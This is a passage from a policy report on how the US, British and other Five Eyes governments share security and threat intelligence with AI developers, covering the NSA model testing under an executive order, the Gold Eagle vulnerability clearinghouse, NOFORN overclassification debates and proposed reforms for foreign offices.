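The NSA issued the statement in response to reports about a different subject. Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation about unexpectedly fast progress in mathematics that might help break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, but it is unclear whether all of them did.

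The companies supplied the information here, but they also learned something from the government's request. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the research and use it to make its own progress. A developer that hears this from the NSA learns which of its projects to protect most carefully. Nothing in the report indicates that officials supported the warning with evidence, such as spies' names or server addresses.

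The exchange stayed secret for months. That secrecy shows that the companies can keep a secret, but not that they received classified information. A developer's own mathematical results are not government information, and the companies had commercial reasons to keep quiet. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the findings posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

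The NSA may now want tighter control over AI work on cryptography. Reuters reported that the agency was considering whether to require US security clearances for sensitive work and first access to significant code-breaking results, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). The agency denied that it was slowing down technology.

A clearance requirement would affect foreign employees far more than any threat briefing does. The developer's British and Indian mathematicians might have to leave a project they had started, and a limited access authorization would rarely help them. The government would also need a legal basis for the requirement, since the companies would own the results.

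Other secret work may be under way. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". These measures might protect models against theft, but they might equally concern what the models themselves could do.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the White House task force on AI. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden role almost certainly influenced the choice of leader. Clayton's position could also help developers receive intelligence, because the director settles disputes between agencies over releasing it and can designate new foreign entities to receive it. If the task force wanted a developer's London office to have a warning, Clayton would have the most power to arrange it.

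CISA, which has long shared warnings with companies, is not on the White House's AI task force. Experts told Geller that its absence could make it harder for the task force to work with infrastructure operators (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026).

### Tests of new models

Three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".

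Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. In return, agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

An assessment of this kind could show a developer which model a spy would most want to steal, even though it isn't a warning about spies. But if the NSA classified its assessment, the people who built the model might be unable to read it. For example, the agency might find that a model could break into a certain kind of power-grid controller, and the person best able to fix the problem might be a Canadian in the developer's San Francisco office. The developer's cleared American employees could tell her to change the model's training, but they couldn't explain what the NSA had found unless the agency approved a version for her.

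The order does not limit the program to American developers. Google DeepMind's London staff could presumably help prepare a model for testing, since the company would be sharing its own technology with the government. Export rules might apply to what they sent, but the American release rules would not apply until the NSA sent back something of its own. The order also lets developers and the government jointly choose which trusted partners get early access to a model, without specifying whether those partners may be foreign.

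Section 3(c) bars the use of these provisions to require licensing or approval for new models. In practice, the government may have more influence than that suggests. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. Defense One reported that, as of late August, it was unclear whether the voluntary program was fully operating. The White House had told developers that the program would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

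### Gold Eagle

Executive Order 14409 also created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers use to break into computers. The Treasury Department had 30 days to set it up with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, in voluntary cooperation with AI companies and infrastructure operators. Its job is to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm they are real and help distribute fixes.

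In July, the White House (2026) announced that the clearinghouse, now called Gold Eagle, had begun to receive and rank reports. It promised "actionable threat and remediation information" for defenders in government and the private sector. The announcement did not list the participants or mention foreign staff. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) noted that the announcement also left unclear how companies would join and which sharing rules would apply.

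By September, the law firm Wiley Rein had explained in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) how Gold Eagle works. It takes in reports of flaws found with AI, removes duplicates, checks the rest and discloses them through VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that CISA already used for ordinary flaws. Gold Eagle does not replace the existing systems for reporting attacks in progress or flaws that people find without AI.

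Sending reports of software flaws through VINCE suits a multinational developer better than a classified channel does. Software makers have to know about a flaw to fix it, and many are foreign or employ foreign engineers, so withholding reports from all foreigners would leave many flaws unfixed. The government could still restrict particular reports, but its use of VINCE suggests that most are unclassified.

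Gold Eagle, however, has a narrower purpose than threat intelligence. In the case of the altered controllers, the developer and the manufacturer could have learned through it that the update system had a flaw and how to repair it. That would have helped the Norwegian contractor as much as anyone. But they probably would not have learned that a foreign service was already using the flaw or planned to start in Norway, which made the repair urgent.

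AI can find flaws faster than companies can repair them, and CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, has called for "ruthless prioritization". A secret report that spies were using a flaw would be a strong reason to repair it first, and officials could raise its priority without giving the reason. The published descriptions of Gold Eagle do not show whether it uses intelligence in this way.

Wiley Rein also advises companies to check whether the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protects what they submit, since Congress has been extending that law only for short periods. If the law lapses, a developer may have to rely on the terms it agreed to when it joined.

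### The planned information-sharing center

The Trump administration proposed a separate AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Other industries, including banking and water, already have centers where members exchange warnings. The plan gave the Department of Homeland Security the lead and focused on sharing information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure, so the center may serve companies that use AI as much as those that develop it.

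On February 3, 2026, Andersen, then CISA's cybersecurity chief, described the status of the AI info-sharing center as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and had no date for its completion, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). We found no later announcement of its launch.

The center's membership rules will matter to multinational developers. If its warnings carry Traffic Light Protocol labels, a member could usually share them with its own foreign employees. If the center also receives classified reports, it will need members with security clearances and a way to keep those reports separate. An American developer's London subsidiary might count as part of the developer for the labeled warnings but as a foreign company for the classified reports.

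Some in the industry doubt that a new body is necessary. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, by IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's information-sharing center, argues for using the existing centers. That would probably be faster, because they already have members and rules. Developers can also form their own organization under the 2015 order on information sharing and ask DHS for clearances, without waiting for the AI-ISAC.

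Developers would benefit if the government recognized AI as critical infrastructure. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that recommended this in August, with CISA as the lead agency. The change would open a range of federal services to the industry, but it would not give anyone clearance to read secret reports.

### Britain and the other allies

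Three British public bodies can help AI developers, and their usual advice does not require a security clearance. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, deals with threats to computers and networks. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of the domestic security service MI5, advises on buildings and staff. The AI Security Institute, in the government's science and technology department, tests AI models.

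The NCSC's Early Warning service is the closest of these to a stream of threat intelligence. A British organization registers its internet addresses and domain names, and the NCSC alerts it when they appear in data about malicious activity. Some of the data comes from sources that are not commercially available. The organization learns that one of its machines may be infected, but not necessarily how the NCSC found out.

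A developer's London office could register its own systems, and an Indian or American employee there could read the alerts. The service is for British organizations, so it would not ordinarily cover servers in San Francisco. It also would not identify an employee whom a foreign intelligence service had recruited. For closer cooperation, the NCSC runs Industry 100, which brings company employees into the center part-time. They need security vetting, and their employers do not automatically get access to what they learn there.

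The NPSA is more useful against insiders. With the NCSC, it publishes *Secure Innovation*, guidance for technology companies on topics including screening investors, choosing partners and protecting research. The Five Eyes countries issued a shared version in October 2024. Security managers in any office can use the guidance, but it is general and doesn't include specifics such as which engineer a spy has approached.

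The AI Security Institute mainly tells developers about their own models. Its researchers test models, sometimes before release, for dangerous abilities and for ways around their safeguards. The British government signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. The test results can help a company fix a weakness that an attacker might use, but they do not identify the attackers.

For a secret report, British officials would use the clearances and caveats already described. In Canada, CSIS can use a power granted in 2024 to brief a developer that has no clearance. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to the NSA, runs a platform that sends technical signs of attack to Australian organizations in its partnership program. The owner of the developer's Australian data center could join the program itself, so the data center's manager could receive warnings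 directly instead of waiting for someone in San Francisco to get permission to forward them.

The five governments also publish joint advice. On June 22, 2026, the heads of their cybersecurity agencies warned in a public statement, listed by the NSA, that AI was "rapidly transforming cyber risk". Such statements, and communiqués like the one Five Eyes ministers issued in Sydney in August, can commit governments to work together, but they cannot give a developer's employee a clearance or supply an originator's consent to release a report.

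Developers also share information with allied governments. OpenAI briefed members of the Five Eyes in April 2026. A company does not need a foreign disclosure officer to describe its own technology to a British agency, although export rules may limit the details. If the agency replied with its own intelligence, British restrictions would apply to the reply, and OpenAI might be unable to share it with everyone who had prepared the briefing.

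### Sharing among the companies

Developers can avoid most of these restrictions when they exchange their own findings. They do this mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025, the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in AI systems, threats to them, and worrying new capabilities.

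The information belongs to the companies, so government classification does not apply and no general rule bars sharing it with foreign employees. If Anthropic found a group of fake accounts trying to copy its models, it could describe the pattern to Google, and Google could pass the description to its researchers in London. The companies may still set their own limits. They have to protect customers' personal data, and competition law discourages rivals from discussing prices or product plans when they share security information.

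A company may also hesitate to admit that an attacker succeeded, because a competitor could use the news against it. The forum is therefore likely to work best for threats that several members share, such as distillation, and less well for an embarrassing theft from one member.

Government secrets can still complicate such an exchange. If the San Francisco developer's head of security learned of a hostile address in a classified briefing, she could not give it to the other companies. If her own engineers had already found the address in the company's logs, she could share it, but she would be wise to have a dated record of the discovery. Without one, it could be hard to show later that the address did not come from the briefing.

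## Is too much withheld, and what would let more through?

Former intelligence officials complain that American agencies mark reports NOFORN out of habit. If they are right, some warnings that could safely go to the British government, and from there to a developer's London office, are never sent. The complaint is credible, but there is no public count of how often agencies use the marking without good reason. Almost all the evidence also concerns allied governments, not companies.

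### NOFORN by default

In *Beyond NOFORN*, Corbett and Danoy (2022) described NOFORN as the US intelligence community's default classification and argued that it no longer works. Sean Corbett, a retired British air force officer, spent two years inside that community trying to improve sharing with close allies, and James Danoy was the US national intelligence manager for Europe. Byman (2025), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, heard the same from officials in several countries. He wrote in *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners* that the marking had become "essentially the default rather than a deliberate decision".

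Both papers put much of the blame on incentives. Analysts risk punishment for wrongly releasing a secret but not for marking a report too strictly. Release also takes work, since an analyst who draws on CIA and NSA reports has to ask each agency for permission. Corbett and Danoy found that merely confirming an earlier release to a Five Eyes partner often took weeks. Many Pentagon analysts handle foreign disclosure as an extra duty with little training. A US official told Byman that a decision might take a day or a month, despite the seven-day standard.

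Prestige is another reason reports are withheld. Corbett and Danoy both saw officials change releasable reports to NOFORN in the hope that readers would take them more seriously. One foreign intelligence official told Byman that information his or her service had given the Five Eyes later carried a NOFORN label.

Corbett and Danoy want "Releasable to FVEY" to be the default, so that an analyst would have to justify anything stricter. They point to Australia's Defence Intelligence Organisation, which already works this way and requires very senior approval for exceptions. They would also give the Director of National Intelligence more power over the agencies and a central office to prepare releasable versions. Byman adopts a former US intelligence official's goal of moving from NOFORN to "YESFORN", which would require collectors or security officers to prove that sharing should not occur.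 Byman also proposes releasing a NOFORN document automatically if officials miss a deadline for deciding, unless it carries significant extra codewords.

### How good is the evidence?

Most of the evidence that too much is withheld is testimony. Byman held more than 35 interviews, all anonymous, and his questions often focused on problems. Corbett and Danoy interviewed several former senior American officials and held a workshop with British and American leaders. All their interviewees strongly favored sharing, and the British government, which would benefit from it, helped pay for the paper. The two papers are also not fully independent, since Byman cites the earlier one repeatedly and an anonymous remark about American sharing policy appears in both, almost word for word.

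The Pentagon's inspectors offer some support. When the Department of Defense Inspector General (2016) examined sharing within the coalition against the Islamic State, senior disclosure officials said that many intelligence staff used NOFORN by default and that this hindered the coalition. These officials ran the release system, so they had less reason than a frustrated ally to exaggerate. But the inspectors relied on interviews and earlier internal reviews and did not publish a sample of wrongly marked documents. One Pentagon office also complained of errors in the draft report.

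There is little later evidence. The Black Vault's *Follow up to DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information* reproduces a finding from December 2016 that the Pentagon's intelligence office had fully carried out only two of 13 earlier recommendations on overclassification and partly carried out the other 11. The newest inspection, the Department of War OIG's *Evaluation of the U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's Intelligence Sharing with Coalition Partners* (2026), has no public version. The OIG lists six open recommendations from it, but the text of all six is classified.

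However, the Federation of American Scientists' *IC Inspector General Finds No Overclassification* reports that an official study by the intelligence community's inspector general could not find a single case of unnecessary classification. The finding surprised the Federation because James Clapper, who later wrote the foreword to *Beyond NOFORN*, had said "We do overclassify" at his confirmation hearing to become Director of National Intelligence. The study does not settle the argument over NOFORN, since a report can be correctly classified as Secret even when there is no good reason to withhold it from Britain.

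Counting NOFORN reports would not show whether too much is withheld either, because some uses of the marking are deliberate. Meduza's *U.S. stops sharing intelligence on Russia–Ukraine talks with Five Eyes allies* (2025) summarizes one example, the 2025 order on the Russia-Ukraine peace talks.

### The case for telling fewer people

Each additional person who receives a warning is another person a foreign service can recruit or hack. Byman accepts this, noting that China and Russia are much better at penetrating Western governments than al-Qaeda ever was, and that all five Five Eyes countries have had serious security failures. A leak can get a human source killed or ruin a collection system that cost billions of dollars. Withholding a warning may lead one developer to lose one model, but losing the source would deprive every developer of the warnings that would have followed.

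Sharing intelligence with companies is riskier than sharing it with governments. A developer needs a warning most when an intruder is already inside its network, but that intruder may be reading the security team's messages. The plot may involve an employee, as it did in the invented tearline about the London engineer. Staff also take what they know to competitors when they change jobs. Foreign investors, including state funds, may expect the board to tell them about a serious threat to the company's main asset. Neither Byman nor Corbett and Danoy weighed these dangers, because they were writing about sharing between governments.

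Allies may also object, particularly for the commercial reasons behind the old UKUSA rules. Trust is already strained. The Atlantic Council's *By alienating its intelligence partners, the US risks losing more than trust* cites reports that Britain, Canada and Colombia may have stopped or changed their intelligence sharing on suspected drug boats. Byman describes how leaks of British intelligence to the American press in 2017 angered London, although cooperation recovered from almost all such episodes. No ally is known to have objected to a warning for an AI developer.

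An audit could show which side is right. Reviewers from outside the originating agency would take a random sample of NOFORN reports on threats to AI developers and decide, paragraph by paragraph, whether a Five Eyes version would have exposed a source. If they found most paragraphs releasable, Byman, and Corbett and Danoy, would be right about the habit of withholding too much. If they upheld most of the markings, or if agencies could trace lost sources to warnings they had shared widely, defenders of the present system would have the better case.

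Byman thinks nobody can measure what more sharing would have achieved. That may be true of its effect on an ally's foreign policy, but its effect on an intrusion is easier to measure. An agency could compare the date it learned of a hostile address with the date that address first appeared in a developer's logs.

### A pilot program for American developers

Section 701 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which the committee approved in May, would have the NSA run a three-year pilot program to share intelligence with AI developers. The NSA would have to write procedures for lowering the classification of what it shares, which could include tearlines and using cleared company staff. The bill would bar the agency from choosing participants in a way that gave one company an advantage over another, which partly addresses the worry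 about commercial use.

The bill would do little for London. It limits the program to a "covered person", who must be a US citizen (evidently meaning an American firm), work on AI models or their infrastructure, and provide those services to an intelligence agency or the Pentagon. Participants would need the NSA's express agreement to pass the intelligence to anyone outside the program other than an American intelligence agency. The San Francisco developer could probably show an unclassified summary to its Indian engineer, because he or she works for the company itself, but it would need permission to send the same summary to a British subsidiary.

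The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), published in August, also supports faster clearances or one-time read-ins for leading AI vendors and researchers. It directs the FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center to develop a strategy for briefing those vendors and researchers on threats. Neither the bill nor these instructions provide for foreign subsidiaries.

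The pilot would at least produce evidence, because the NSA would have to send Congress an unclassified report on how well the sharing had worked and whether it had protected sources. The agency could still put the details in a classified annex.

Five broader changes could let more intelligence reach offices abroad. The table shows which rule each would alter. Ideas labeled "Analysis" extend an existing practice to AI developers and have no known published proposal.

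| Change | What would have to change | Who could change it | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing for Five Eyes release | ODNI's marking guidance, and the separate disclosure policy for military intelligence | The Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Defense | Corbett and Danoy, for allied governments |
| A cleared security cell in each country | The requirement for a contract or other official sponsor | The Defense Department and each host government | Analysis; the Senate committee supports faster clearances for AI vendors |
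| Mutual recognition of clearances | American limits on foreign citizens and foreign companies | The President, the Defense Department and allied governments | Analysis; Corbett and Danoy propose a shared database of cleared people |
| A joint allied threat statement | No rule, but every originator must consent | The five countries' cybersecurity agencies | Analysis |
| A license-free community | The release procedure in Directive 403 | The Director of National Intelligence, with allied governments | Analysis, based on an export exemption |

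### Writing for Five Eyes release from the start

Directive 403 already requires agencies to keep restrictive markings to a minimum. Corbett and Danoy would also make analysts explain each NOFORN marking. Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand could then receive many reports as soon as an agency finished them. Agencies would need more disclosure officers and better training, and more people would see each secret. Collectors might also leave out details to protect themselves.

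A wider REL TO line removes only the first obstacle for a developer. It does not help a company without a cleared site or a British engineer in San Francisco, and the British government would still need the originator's consent to pass a report to a cleared London office. Automatic release after a deadline would shorten the ally's wait but leave these other limits in place.

Adding countries to the release list would help some offices more than a faster decision would. Byman describes a newer arrangement, the Framework Intelligence Group, through which the United States releases Secret information to 13 other members, including Norway, Japan, France and Germany. If the NSA had written its warning about the altered controllers for this group, Norway would have been on the list from the start, but the offices in Dublin and Zurich would still have been left out.

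The most useful default for developers would be an unclassified tearline in every report that concerns one of them, with a sentence allowing the company's staff to read it whatever their nationality. ODNI's rules already call for tearlines in most threat reports, so only the sentence would be new. The originator would have to leave out some detail and give up some control.

### A cleared security cell in each country

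Suppose the developer had three or four cleared security employees in each of San Francisco, London and Brisbane, with access to an approved room in each city. Each group could receive classified warnings from its own government and turn them into instructions for colleagues.

This would give the company somewhere to receive releasable reports, which a wider REL TO line alone would not do. The American cell is partly possible now, since DHS can sponsor individuals for clearances and agencies can hold one-time briefings. In Britain, a company normally needs a contract to get a clearance, so officials would have to accept that protecting an AI developer is reason enough to grant one. The governments would have to vet people who might soon change jobs, and the company would have to pay for rooms it used only a few times a year.

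National caveats would still keep the cells from working as one team. If each government knew half of a plot, neither cell could share its half with the other without permission. The cells therefore depend on agencies also writing more reports for release.

### Recognizing each other's clearances

According to Corbett and Danoy, the Five Eyes governments already accept one another's standards for vetting people, but paperwork causes delays. Officials typically have to send proof of a clearance six weeks before a meeting, and visitors sometimes miss the meeting because the proof has not arrived. Corbett and Danoy propose a shared database of everyone in the five countries who holds a clearance.

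If the governments built a database of everyone with access to secrets, and it covered company employees, the developer's British deputy could more easily attend an urgent classified briefing in San Francisco, provided an American agency approved the visit. They could build it without changing their citizenship rules, but keeping it up to date would be expensive, and it would be an obvious target for spies.

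Full recognition would mean treating a cleared British company or employee much like an American one. The President would have to amend Clinton's order on clearances, and the Defense Department would have to rewrite parts of its contractor rules. Even then, the deputy's nationality would bar him from seeing NOFORN material.

Only one of Corbett and Danoy's ideas addresses that barrier directly. They suggest giving allied officials who work inside American agencies the privileges and obligations of dual citizens during their posting, so that NOFORN would no longer exclude them. Extending this to a company's staff would be much harder to defend, because an allied official works in a government building under government supervision, while the deputy answers to a private employer.

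### A joint allied threat statement

The five governments' cybersecurity agencies could issue a regular warning specifically for AI developers. They already issue joint advice, so they would not need a new law. The closest American proposal is the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, a bill in Congress that would have the NSA write an "AI Security Playbook" on defending advanced AI from theft, but the playbook would come from only one country's agency.

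A public statement would not be subject to restrictions on citizenship, clearances, storage or employment. The staff in Dublin and the contractor in Norway could both read it. The agencies could also send a fuller version to named developers and data center owners and state that all their relevant employees may see it.

But the statement could include only what every originator agreed to release widely. It could describe how spies approach researchers, but probably not the 250 unpublished addresses from the San Francisco case or the name of the engineer in London. Five governments would also have to agree on the wording, and the theft might be over before they did. A warning from two or three of them could be faster and more specific.

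### A license-free community

The most ambitious model comes from AUKUS, the security partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in 2021. Since September 1, 2024, an interim rule in the Federal Register (2024) has let companies in the three countries exchange most military equipment and technical data without an American export license.

Both parties to a transfer must be "authorized users". An American company qualifies by registering with the State Department, while a British or Australian one needs the department's approval, according to Thompson Hine's *State Department Largely Adopts Proposed Rule Extending License Exemptions* (2024). The final rule, published in the Federal Register, covers transfers within the physical territory of the three countries. The most sensitive items stay on an Excluded Technology List, which the final rule did not narrow,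 according to DLA Piper (2026).

More defense trade may soon be exempt from case-by-case licensing. The Korea Daily's *ITAR general license* (2026) reported on December 3 that the State Department wants to exempt less sensitive defense items, which could help South Korea.

Adding AI developers to the AUKUS exemption would release almost no threat intelligence, because such intelligence rarely needs an export license. The obstacle is the need for the originator's consent, which the export rules do not govern.

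But governments could copy the design. The Director of National Intelligence could use the power to designate foreign entities under Directive 403 to approve a list of vetted British and Australian offices and data centers. Agencies could then send them certain kinds of warning directly. An exclusion list would hold back information about human sources and sensitive collection methods, along with anything an ally had restricted. The London office might then receive a list of addresses within hours, without a separate decision for each report.

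Originators would give up their case-by-case control, so they would probably insist on a long exclusion list. Officials would have to recheck companies whenever their investors changed. Byman quotes the intelligence scholar Jennifer Sims, who argues that the "least trusted" participant generally determines the quality of what a group shares. If one data center owner had poor security, it would put the whole group at risk, and agencies might start sending every member only warnings they would be happy to publish.
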